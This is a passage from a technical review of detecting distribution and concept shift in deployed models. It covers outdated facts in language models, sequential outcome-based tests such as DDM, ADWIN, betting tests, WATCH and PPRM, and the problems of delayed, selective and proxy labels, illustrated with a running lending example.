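None of these studies measures how often P(X) and P(Y|X) change together in deployed systems. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), who worked on monitoring at the telecommunications company Ericsson, point out in *Time to Retrain?* that many label-free detectors rely on the two changing at the same time, which is not guaranteed. The available cases include relationships that changed along with the inputs, inputs that changed harmlessly, and, for the veterans, outcomes that changed before most of the inputs did.

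Published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often these failures occur. A hospital system can discover that its model has deteriorated if it records outcomes, such as deaths and admissions, for millions of patients. Without outcome data, failures that input monitors miss entirely go unnoticed, so they are the least likely to be published. Operators also have little reason to write a paper about a model that works steadily for years. These biases push an estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is.

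### Outdated facts in language models

Language models provide more examples, because many facts change after a model's training ends. The question "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" looks the same before and after an election, but the correct answer may be different.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become less confident about questions whose answers have changed since their training cutoff. The study used 3,511 questions about who held a position or owned an organisation, with dated answers from the Wikidata database. The six models had up to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. A fact counted as changed if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026.

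Confidence was almost useless for separating changed facts from unchanged ones. Measures based on the models' outputs had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. It misses a changed fact when the model gives the same outdated name each time.

Confidence can still fall despite these figures. The models answered only 8% to 24% of questions about unchanged facts correctly, and they may be just as unsure of their wrong answers to those questions. An alarm at the 80th percentile of entropy caught 45% of the answers that named a former office-holder from before the cutoff, compared with about 20% if entropy were unrelated to the problem. It missed the other 55%, and 31% of these outdated answers had lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

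Language models' reports of what they know are also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested these reports with dated financial facts. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but the model still reported knowing the answers for the next seven quarters. GPT-5 underreported its knowledge, answering 76% of the questions correctly while reporting that it knew only 38%.

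A better signal came from outside the model. Elbadry and colleagues calculated how often each fact had changed before the cutoff and estimated the probability of a further change as

1 − e^(−ρt)

where ρ is the number of past changes per year and t is the number of years since the cutoff. If a post changed hands four times in 20 years, ρ is 0.2, and the estimate after two years is 33%. This simple rule had an AUROC of 0.709. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) provides labels of a similar kind for 4,031 questions, sorted by how often their answers change.

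Elbadry and colleagues got even better results by training a small classifier on the models' internal activations, using labels for which facts had changed. On facts held out of training, its AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.93. If an operator could check only 20% of answers against an up-to-date source, this classifier would find 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the rule based on past changes and 45% for entropy.

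This is consistent with the equal-marginals proof. The classifier can predict which facts were likely to change, using what the model learned before its cutoff and labels from after the cutoff for other facts. But if a governor stands for re-election after the cutoff, the classifier gives the question of who holds the office the same score whether the governor wins or loses.

Some changes are easy to predict, such as the departure of a governor who has reached a term limit. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of models that search the web, tested them on facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models. Without searching, one model, Luna, answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, which gives some idea of how many such changes a model can predict.

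## Tests on observed outcomes

Kolla and colleagues compared the predictions of the veterans' risk score with later deaths and hospital stays and found that its performance had declined. Outcomes can reveal a pure concept shift because the probability of a batch of inputs and outcomes depends on P(Y|X), which has changed, as well as on P(X). The equal-marginals proof therefore does not cover tests that use outcomes.

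The simplest way to use outcomes is to track the model's mistakes. For each applicant, the lender records a 1 if the model was wrong and a 0 if it was right. When the large employer closes, the average of these numbers rises from 10% to 30%. We still assume that the lender soon learns whether every applicant would repay, including those it refuses. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, point out that such detectors react only when performance suffers, which avoids many false alarms. They add that these detectors need quick feedback, which is not always available.

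### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose the lender decides in advance to collect n outcomes and test them once. To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, it needs about

n = [(z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

outcomes. Here z_α is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and z_β is 1.282 for a power of 90%. A rise from 10% to 30% takes about 30 outcomes, and a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 2,070. The size of the rise is squared in the denominator, so small losses of accuracy are very expensive to detect.

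The formula's bell-curve approximation is rough for small samples. With 30 outcomes and an alarm at seven or more errors, the false-alarm rate is 2.6% and the power is 84%.

The lender could detect the change more easily if it knew which group to test. Among type A applicants, the error rate rises from 10% to 50%. A test on nine type A outcomes, with an alarm at three or more errors, has 91% power and a 5.3% false-alarm rate, and it needs only about 18 applicants in total. But a lender that does not know which group will change has to test all of them, and each extra test adds to the risk of a false alarm.

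### DDM and ADWIN

Most operators want to check continually instead of once. An early method for this is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama and colleagues published in 2004. It works as follows:

1. After each outcome, calculate the error rate p so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/t), where t is the number of outcomes.
2. Remember the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
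3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2 · s_min, issue a warning and start to store the new cases.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3 · s_min, declare a drift, retrain the model on the stored cases and start again.

Suppose the lender's error rate (p) has been 10% over 1,000 applicants. Its standard error (s) is then 0.95 percentage points, so DDM signals drift when p + s reaches about 12.8%. This takes about 100 applicants after the closure. If the lender had already seen 10,000 applicants, it would take about 310, because the longer record of good decisions dilutes the new errors.

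ADWIN (adaptive windowing), Bifet and Gavaldà's 2007 method, reduces this problem by discarding old errors. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the average errors of the two parts differ by enough, it drops the older part.

Another variant, EDDM, measures the distance between consecutive errors. The lender's errors are on average 10 applicants apart before the closure and about 3 apart afterwards. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average distance and declares a drift when the result falls below 90% of its highest past value. According to Khan and Sadaoui, it is better than DDM at finding gradual changes and worse at finding sudden ones, and noise makes it prone to false alarms.

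### Betting against unchanged risk

Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher applies an ordinary two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If the checks continue forever, a false alarm is certain. The researcher could divide the 5% among the checks, but this makes each check less sensitive.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this problem with a test that operators can check after every outcome. They define the risk as the model's average loss, which for the lender is its error rate. The two hypotheses are

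H₀: new risk ≤ old risk + ε

H₁: new risk > old risk + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. A shift that lowers the risk, or raises it by less than ε, should not cause an alarm.

The test resembles a gambler who bets against H₀. Let m be the highest acceptable error rate, and let Zᵢ be 1 if the model is wrong about applicant i and 0 if it is right. The gambler starts with one dollar, and after t applicants has

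Kₜ = (1 + λ₁(Z₁ − m)) · … · (1 + λₜ(Zₜ − m))

The gambler must choose the stake λᵢ, between 0 and 1/m, before seeing outcome i. If the true error rate is at most m, each factor averages at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The lender raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

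Suppose the lender sets m to 10% and every stake to 2.22, the best choice if the error rate rises to 30%. Each error triples the gambler's wealth, and each correct decision reduces it by 22%. If the bet starts when the employer closes, the wealth reaches 20 after about 22 applicants on average. If the error rate rises to 12% instead, reaching 20 takes roughly 1,450 applicants with the best stake for that rate. A real lender does not know the new error rate in advance and has to adjust its stakes as it learns, so it would usually need more outcomes.

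The lender also knows its old error rate only from a sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore calculate an upper confidence bound U on the old risk and a lower bound Lₜ on the new one. For this version of the test, Lₜ is the smallest value of m against which the gambler has not yet won enough. The alarm rule is

Lₜ > U + ε

and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. This caution has a cost. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 old labelled cases, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test could raise an alarm only once Lₜ was 7.5 points above that measured rate.

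A single bet is a poor choice for a system that has worked well for years, because with the fixed stake above, the gambler would lose almost everything in that time and need many errors to recover. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new bet at every case and raising an alarm when any of them succeeds. With endless new bets, one will eventually win by luck, so the guarantee becomes that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. If the lender wants that average to be at least 20,000 applicants, it must wait for a bet to reach 20,000 dollars. A bet that starts at the closure reaches that amount after about 67 applicants on average.

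The method can distinguish harmful changes from merely visible ones if it has labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones and set an alarm for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Of three distortions, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looked the least serious to a person. On everyday photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently triggered the alarm.

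Later methods extend this approach. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected detection delay is inversely related to the rise in risk, so more harmful changes are detected sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops risk monitoring for operators with few labels.

### Outcomes that are unusual for their inputs

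An error rate counts every mistake equally, but some outcomes are much more surprising than others. Conditional novelty detection measures how unusual an outcome is given its input. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of bicycle rentals, which peak at around 8:00 and 18:00. A count that is normal at 8:00 could be very unusual at 3:00, although neither the hour nor the count is unusual by itself. For an agent, the input could be its history and action, and the outcome its next observation.

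A common approach is to give each case a score, such as the gap between the predicted and actual outcome, and compare it with the scores of n old cases:

p = (1 + number of old cases with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few old cases were as surprising as the new one. Wu and colleagues refine the p-value by giving more weight to old cases with similar inputs. They also use the new cases to estimate which outcomes are normal for each input, which helps when old cases are scarce. Their procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the cases it flags. The proof assumes that P(X) has not changed, though they report that the procedure still works under some changes to P(X) in practice.

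This is useful for finding a fraudulent payment or a faulty sensor reading, but it would not help the lender much. Before the closure, 10% of type A applicants defaulted, so a type A default has a p-value of about 0.1, and the lender would never flag one at a 5% threshold. After the closure such defaults become common, but the lender has to combine evidence from many cases to notice this.

### WATCH

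In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) combine p-values by betting on them. Their monitor is meant to adapt to mild covariate shifts, raise an alarm for harmful ones, and tell covariate shift from concept shift. Suppose a hospital uses a patient's age to predict the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Compared with the training data, a few more young adults would be a mild covariate shift, and many more elderly patients could be an extreme one. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would cause a concept shift.

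WATCH calculates a p-value for each new case from the gap between prediction and outcome, with random tie-breaking. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler then bets that they are not, and each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1 (and has nothing to do with the tolerance above). With ε = −1, the gambler profits from small p-values, so a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. WATCH spreads the wealth over these bets and raises an alarm when the total has grown by a chosen factor c.

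Meanwhile, another gambler bets on p-values that depend only on the inputs. When this gambler has won enough, WATCH starts adapting to a change in the inputs. It trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, uses it to estimate p₁(x)/p₀(x), and weights the old cases by this ratio. If more young adults arrive, the hospital's old records of young adults count for more, so WATCH compares the new patients with a suitable reference group.

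The two gamblers' results also provide a diagnosis:

| Bets on outcomes | Bets on inputs | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Change detected | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Change detected | Extreme covariate shift |
| Alarm | No change detected | Concept shift |

The table has no row for both kinds of shift at once. If the employer's closure lowers repayment and also brings in more type A applicants, both gamblers win, and the table leads the lender to diagnose extreme covariate shift. The lender might then collect more data on type A applicants in general, when it needs recent outcomes.

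The chance that WATCH ever raises a false alarm is at most 1/c, provided that P(Y|X) has not changed and the estimated weights are correct. Poor weights can therefore also cause an alarm. The general theorem allows a new case to depend on the set of past cases but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues omitted this necessary condition from earlier versions of the paper, but it does not affect the covariate-shift test that WATCH uses.

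WATCH adapted well to mild shifts in experiments. In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so no alarm was needed. An unweighted version of the monitor raised one anyway, while WATCH adapted and produced narrower intervals. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did for the most severe one.

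Prinster and colleagues also measured how many cases each monitor needed to detect a concept shift. They compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests, which tracked how often the prediction intervals missed the true value. Two of the columns below are for monitors with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the other two are for monitors that average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms.

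| Data | WATCH, 1% | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% | WATCH, 20,000 cases | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as the other monitor under the 1% limit, but its advantage was much smaller under the other limit and disappeared for bicycle rentals. WATCH was probably faster partly because it uses the size of each error, while the other monitor recorded only whether the interval missed. The weighting reduces alarms for harmless shifts, but it did not make WATCH faster, since the unweighted version had almost the same delays.

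WATCH still tests for change more than for harm. Its betting strategy can also gain from large p-values, which become more common when the model's errors shrink, so a concept shift that improves the predictions could trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas criticised earlier betting methods of this type for similar reasons. In their simulations, such a method behaved much the same during slow drift, whether the drift was harmless or harmful. An operator who wants to know whether accuracy has dropped below an acceptable level should test the risk directly.

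### No universal detector of concept shift

Even with labels, no detector can find every concept shift. Some detectors use a model's loss as a sign that P(Y|X) has changed. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) prove that P(Y|X) can change without affecting the best available model or its loss, and that the best model's loss can change while P(Y|X) stays the same.

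A counting argument proves that a change can go unnoticed. With m inputs and two possible labels, there are 2ᵐ ways to assign the correct answers. A limited class of models can produce far fewer sets of predictions, and the number of mistakes is always between 0 and m. If m is large enough, two different assignments must therefore have the same best model and the same number of mistakes. Switching from one assignment to the other changes neither the best model nor its error rate. More than 4(d + 1) inputs are enough, where d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way.

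The lender could have a version of this problem. Suppose repayment falls from 90% to 80% for type A and from 10% to zero for type B. The model is now wrong for 20% of type A applicants and no type B applicants, so its overall error rate is still 10%, and a test on the error rate would miss the change.

Whether the change has harmed the lender depends on how the lender measures loss. Its accuracy is the same, but defaults among the applicants it approves have doubled. Suppose it assigns a loss of 1 to approving someone who defaults and 0.1 to refusing someone who would repay. The average loss then rises from 0.055 to 0.10. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works with any bounded loss, so the lender could detect the change by tracking this loss instead of the error rate.

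The opposite failure, an alarm without concept shift, is also less serious for an operator who cares about harm. If the loss rises because difficult cases have become more common, an alarm is a mistake for someone looking for concept shift, but the model is in fact doing worse. The theorem therefore limits what an operator can conclude about P(Y|X) from the loss, but does not affect the guarantees of a test on the loss itself.

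Hinder and colleagues' experiments are more of a concern in practice, because DDM and ADWIN often raised alarms when nothing had changed. In one test on electricity prices, there were at most seven stretches without drift, and DDM with a nearest-neighbour classifier raised alarms in an average of 5.4 of them. ShapeDD, which doesn't use labels, averaged 0.2. It also had a better F1 score for detecting concept shift, 0.36 compared with 0.18 for DDM.

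Hinder and colleagues recommend using such detectors to find when something may have changed, and then testing whether P(Y|X) is different. This is sensible when the inputs change too. In their simulated streams, every concept shift came with a change in the inputs, so ShapeDD had something to detect. The recommendation would fail for a pure concept shift, where only P(Y|X) changes, if the detector used only inputs. But they also count tests on the joint distribution P(X,Y) as "unsupervised", and those tests can detect a pure concept shift because they use outcomes.

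### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) object more broadly in *The Window Dilemma* that the results of most detectors depend on which periods they compare. In one example, the average of a variable rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that splits this stretch in the middle compares an average of about 2.5 with one of about 7.5, a difference of 5, although the true average rose by 10.

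The choice of periods can also determine whether a change appears. If a lender's error rate rises every January and falls again in February, a change appears between months but not between years. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection is ill-posed, both for this reason and because operators of real systems can rarely check whether a reported drift happened. They add that better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove the detector was right, since retraining on recent data often helps anyway.

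The test compared models that reset after an alarm with models that used no detector, on 11 data streams. The median ranks below are out of 22 methods, and lower is better.

| Model | Use of drift detection | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | None | 13 |
| Single decision tree | DDM | 9 |
| Single decision tree | ADWIN | 12 |
| Single decision tree | None, reset at fixed intervals | 13 |
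| Random forest | None, trained once | 14 |
| Random forest | None, retrained regularly on all past data | 3 |
| Adaptive random forest | Built in | 2 |

A regularly retrained random forest, which combines many decision trees, performed far better than a single tree with DDM or ADWIN. But the two approaches differ in both the type of model and the way it adapts. Among the single trees, DDM helped somewhat and ADWIN hardly at all. The best method overall used drift detection, but on many streams it lost much of its advantage when it could update only as often as the retrained forests. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of model often matters more than drift detection, but they also state that detection is not pointless.

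These results mainly concern detectors used to trigger retraining. An operator with plenty of labels who can retrain cheaply may not need an alarm for that purpose. A hospital or lender may still want one so that it can stop relying on a model while someone investigates.

The objection about verification is also weaker for tests of harm than for tests of change. An operator can test whether a model's error rate exceeds 15% without knowing whether or when the world changed, and further outcomes can confirm or contradict the result. The result still depends on the period tested. Suppose the lender's error rate is 10% for 10,000 applicants and 30% for the next 1,000. The average since deployment is 11.8%, so a test on that average with a limit of 15% should not raise an alarm, while a test on the latest 1,000 should. The lender has to decide how long a loss of accuracy must last before it counts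 as harm.

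## Outcomes that arrive late, rarely or selectively

So far, the lender has quickly learned whether every applicant would repay, even those it refused. Real operators know much less. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use two factors to describe whether a monitor has the outcome of case k at time t:

O_k(t) = 1[k + Δ_k ≤ t] · A_k

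The first factor is 0 until the delay Δ_k has passed and 1 afterwards. The second, A_k, is 1 if someone eventually supplies the outcome and 0 otherwise. The monitor can use the case only when both are 1.

### Waiting for outcomes

The delay before an outcome is known ranges from hours to years. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues report in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* that the bank BGL BNP Paribas typically waits 10 days for a transaction's correct label, then takes 28 days to check and deploy a retrained model. For the veterans' risk score, the delay is 90 days. In consumer credit, Solozobov puts it at 12 to 36 months, the time a loan takes to mature.

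At BGL BNP Paribas, where about 5,300 transactions arrive every 10 days, the old model handles about 20,000 transactions after a sudden change before a model trained on the new outcomes can replace it. When Simonetto and colleagues ignored these delays, they overestimated the benefit of drift detectors by up to 40%. They also applied the same delays to a dataset of electricity prices, where the best strategy was never to retrain.

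Long delays can make an outcome monitor useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector on a model that predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment, an outcome that may not be known for months or longer. When labels arrived instantly, the detector raised an alarm soon after the model began to deteriorate, but with realistic delays it raised none before the simulation ended.

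Late labels may also describe a relationship that no longer exists. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the label delay with the time a change takes to unfold. Labels arrive before the new relationship has replaced the old one if the delay is a quarter as long as the change, but if the delay is twice as long, the old relationship has disappeared by the time its labels arrive. A lender that waits a year for outcomes has a delay twice as long as the change if a large employer closes over six months.

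During the delay, the lender has only the new applications, its model's predictions and the outcomes of older loans. Xu and Klabjan (2020), in *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*, combine six signals from such data. Two use late labels. The other four use only inputs and serve as early indicators, which can speed up detection if the inputs change too. After a pure concept shift, however, the four input signals have nothing to detect, and they would outvote the two label-based signals in a simple majority vote. Xu and Klabjan use a tailored voting rule instead.

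Until a case's label arrives, Prati and de Faria count the case using an estimate from the model's predicted probabilities, which they recalibrate on the labels that have already arrived. The recalibration lags by the length of the delay, so the estimates still reflect the old input–output relationship. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), label-free estimates of this general kind typically make a model look better than it is after a concept shift.

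The first outcomes to arrive can also be misleading. Suppose the lender makes one-year loans. After six months, some borrowers have defaulted but nobody has finished repaying, so every known outcome is a default. The lender can avoid this bias by recording whether each loan defaults within a fixed period, and counting a loan only once it reaches that age. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), which uses data from the Australian bank CommBank, defines its outcome as default within five months.

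### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Sometimes labels arrive promptly but are too expensive to collect for every case. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* proposes a method, PPRM, that combines a few true labels with many labels from another model. It works as follows:

1. At each time step, collect n inputs with true labels and N without. The experiments used 1 and 15.
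2. Have a labelling model, such as a large language model, produce a synthetic label for every input.
3. On the unlabelled inputs, calculate the monitored model's average loss as if the synthetic labels were correct.
4. On the labelled inputs, calculate how far the synthetic labels misstate the loss, and correct the estimate by that amount.
5. Average the estimates over time and apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test for a rise in risk beyond a set tolerance.

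The estimate for one time step is

risk = η · S_unlabelled + (T_labelled − η · S_labelled)

where S is the average loss according to the synthetic labels, T is the average loss according to the true ones, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels.

Suppose η is 1 and, judged by the synthetic labels, the lender's model is wrong about 12% of recent applicants. Among 100 applicants with known outcomes, the model made 28 errors, but the synthetic labels give only 11. The corrected estimate is 12% + 28% − 11% = 29%. Even a very inaccurate labelling model causes no bias, because the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, so the two synthetic terms cancel on average.

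A good labelling model makes the estimate less noisy. PPRM chooses η from past data to minimise the noise, and sets it near zero if the synthetic losses are unrelated to the true ones. With the best η, the share of the variance that the synthetic labels remove is

ρ² · N/(N + n)

where ρ is the correlation between the two losses. With 15 unlabelled inputs per labelled one, a correlation of 0.5 removes 23% of the variance, which is worth about 30% more true labels. A correlation of 0.8 removes 60%, which is worth 2.5 times as many. The actual benefit is smaller, since the synthetic labels also widen the range of possible estimates and the test has to allow for this.

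In the first experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average risk crossed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a test that used only the true labels. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm.

The second experiment monitored a small question-answering language model, with other language models acting as judges to supply the synthetic labels. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average risk crossed the limit at step 280. The test with only true labels detected the crossing at about step 530. PPRM detected it at step 509 with the weakest judge and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, which cut the delay after the crossing by about a third compared with using only true labels. These experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a system where each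 alarm takes substantial resources to handle.

PPRM's guarantee on false alarms holds for any kind of shift, but its speed advantage may not, because both experiments changed the inputs. If the labelling model was trained on loans made before the employer closed, it would keep labelling type A applicants as good borrowers, and only the true outcomes would reveal the problem. PPRM also needs true labels from a random sample of current cases. It therefore helps when labels are scarce, but does not solve the problem of labels that arrive a year late or never arrive for some groups.

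### Choosing which labels to buy

Another way to save labels is to request them only when there are signs of a change. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) first runs a test that needs no labels. One version of this test tracks the classifier's uncertainty, and another compares each feature's distribution with its past distribution. If the test suggests a change, the method requests labels for cases from before and after that point. A second test then checks whether the relationship between inputs and labels differs between the two periods.

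This worked well on some real data. On the USENET1 dataset, the uncertainty version detected every drift, and its classifier reached 85% accuracy using 31% of the labels, compared with 83% for DDM using all of them. The feature version triggered no label requests, and its accuracy was 57%, the same as without any updates.

On 4CR, an artificial dataset in which the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, both versions requested no labels and missed every drift, while DDM detected the drifts reliably. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The second test could have found the drifts, but it never ran. By the equal-marginals proof, the full procedure cannot detect a pure concept shift more often than its first test raises false alarms.

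Pham and colleagues avoid this problem with CDSeer, which they developed with Ericsson. It requests labels on a regular schedule, whether or not anything looks unusual:

1. Group the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters of similar cases, and ask an expert to label one case from each cluster.
2. Keep the 15 newest labels, and spread them to nearby unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a second model, the inspector, on the result.
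4. Compare the inspector's predictions with the deployed model's, and raise an alarm if they start to disagree more often.

Three of the test datasets contained concept shifts without any change in the inputs. The table compares CDSeer with ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels when its classifier has low confidence, and with a standard detector that uses every label.

| Data | Accuracy without a detector | Accuracy with CDSeer | Labels for CDSeer | Accuracy with ECHO | Labels for ECHO | Accuracy with all labels |
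|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson routers | 96.6% | 96.8% | 0.6% | 94.6% | 48.1% | 97.9% |
| SEA (artificial) | 95.9% | 95.6% | 0.6% | 86.4% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Sine (artificial) | 73.7% | 76.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% | 0.03% | 73.6% |

On the router data, CDSeer found all the concept shifts, and 71% of its alarms were correct, compared with 14% for ECHO. It made 80 requests for labels in a month of data, while ECHO made 22,459. However, the deployed model's accuracy rose only a little, and on SEA it fell slightly. ECHO's accuracy is not directly comparable because ECHO uses its own classifier. The 0.6% seems to cover only the labels used for detection, and retraining after an alarm may require more.

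CDSeer depends on similar cases having the same label. This is reasonable for Sine, where a curve separates the two classes exactly. CDSeer would work less well for the lender, whose type A applicants repay half the time after the closure. A single label would make the whole group look like either good or bad borrowers. CDSeer also needs an expert who can supply labels on request, and no expert can say today whether a new borrower will repay next year.

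### Random audits of familiar inputs

A detector that collects labels only for uncertain cases can miss shifts, as ECHO did on the Sine dataset. Few inputs there produced low-confidence predictions, so ECHO collected almost no labels and found only half of the shifts.

The equal-marginals proof extends to any rule that never requests labels for certain inputs. Suppose the lender buys an applicant's outcome only when its model is less than 80% confident about that applicant. The model is 90% confident about type A applicants, so the lender buys none of their outcomes. When type A applicants start to default, the applications and the purchased outcomes keep the same distribution, so no test on them can detect the change.

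The remedy is to give every case some chance of an audit, including the most familiar ones. If the lender audits a fixed share of all cases at random, the audited cases are representative, so its estimate of the error rate is unbiased. Prati and de Faria point out that the drawback is a smaller sample. The earlier test on type A applicants needed nine outcomes for 91% power. If the lender audits 2% of applicants, it needs about 900 applicants to collect nine type A outcomes, since half of all applicants are type B.

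Random audits are inefficient for rare outcomes. In one collection of credit card transactions that Prati and de Faria use, 0.173% are fraudulent. An operator that audits a random 10% of transactions would have to process about 17,300 transactions in total for a 95% chance of verifying at least one fraud. This assumes that frauds occur independently, but in these data they cluster in time, so the wait could be longer.

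An operator can reduce auditing costs by auditing a larger share of suspicious cases than of familiar ones. For example, it could audit a random 50% of suspicious cases and 2% of familiar ones, then count each audited suspicious case 2 times and each audited familiar case 50 times to keep the overall estimate unbiased. The larger weights make the estimate noisier, but the operator can still detect when the relationship between familiar inputs and outcomes has changed.

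### Refused applicants

A lender observes repayment only for people who receive a loan. Researchers call such data selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The 2012 Lending Club data in *Hidden Tails* (2026) include 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 rejected applications, so 86% of the applications have no outcome.

The problem also occurs outside lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes bail decisions, where a court cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists cases in medical testing, child welfare and policing.

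With selective labels, the lender eventually learns if it has approved someone who defaults, but it never learns if it has refused someone who would have repaid. Suppose the lender refuses type B applicants, and the share of them who would repay rises from 10% to 90%. The model's accuracy over all applicants falls from 90% to 50%. But the mix of applicants is the same, and type A borrowers still repay 90% of the time, so the lender's input and outcome monitors both show no change, however long it waits.

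Selective labels also distort comparisons between models. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that evaluated its model only on previously accepted borrowers. The lender estimated that 1.4% of the applicants the model would approve were bad risks, but the true figure was 21%.

Kozodoi and colleagues also had data from Monedo, a lender that had approved some loans at random. They used these loans to measure how well a model would do on all applicants. Estimates of its AUROC from accepted borrowers alone were off by about 0.12. A Bayesian method reduced this error to 0.01. It gave each rejected applicant a prior probability of default, drew many possible outcomes and averaged the results. In simulations, even poor priors gave better estimates than leaving out the rejected applicants.

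This is good evidence that the method helps to evaluate a model, but the method does not detect a new change among rejected applicants. If a lender rejects all type B applicants because it estimates that only 10% would repay, it will see no outcomes that contradict this estimate, even after the figure rises to 90%.

Random approvals would provide that evidence. If the lender grants loans to five random type B applicants and raises an alarm when three or more repay, the false-alarm rate is 0.9% and the power is 99%. If nothing has changed, however, four or five of these loans will usually default. The lender still has to wait for the outcomes. Random approvals are easier to justify for small loans than for decisions such as bail, where a mistake could put people in danger.

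### When the label stops measuring the target

Outcome monitoring checks a model against the recorded label, which may not be the outcome the operator cares about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that in practice researchers rarely measure the ideal outcome. A label that was once a good substitute for that outcome can also become a bad one.

This could happen with a label like CommBank's, default within five months. Suppose that 10% of a lender's approved borrowers default, all within five months. The lender then reduces payments for the first six months of each loan, and 20% of borrowers default, all after the reduced payments end. The five-month label now records no defaults, so the measured error rate among approved borrowers falls from 10% to zero while the true rate doubles. Collecting more of these labels would make the lender more confident in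 the wrong conclusion.

In other cases, the monitor raises an alarm, but the usual response of retraining the model makes things worse. The mental health model above predicts whether someone will seek treatment. Suppose a clinic uses such a model to find people who need treatment, and at first everyone who needs it seeks it. Then a nearby hospital closes, and half of those people stop seeking treatment. According to the recorded labels, the model now flags too many people. If the clinic retrains it on the new labels, the model learns to predict who can still get to a hospital. Its measured accuracy recovers, but it no longer flags many of the people who need help.

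The veterans' risk score may be a real example. Its label counts deaths and hospital stays, and the pandemic kept some sick people away from hospitals. Part of the apparent fall in risk could therefore reflect lower hospital use rather than better health, although the published figures do not separate the two.

An operator can check for this problem by measuring the target in a second way for a random sample of cases. The lender could follow some loans to the end of their term, and the clinic could interview some of the people its model did not flag. If the second measure starts to diverge from the recorded label, the operator needs to change the label before retraining the model.

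## World-model prediction error in simulated environments

An AI agent that controls a robot or plays a game sees an outcome at every step, whereas a lender may wait years for one. After the agent chooses an action, its world model predicts the next observation. The prediction error is the difference between that prediction and the actual observation. The actual observation serves as the label, so nobody has to supply one.

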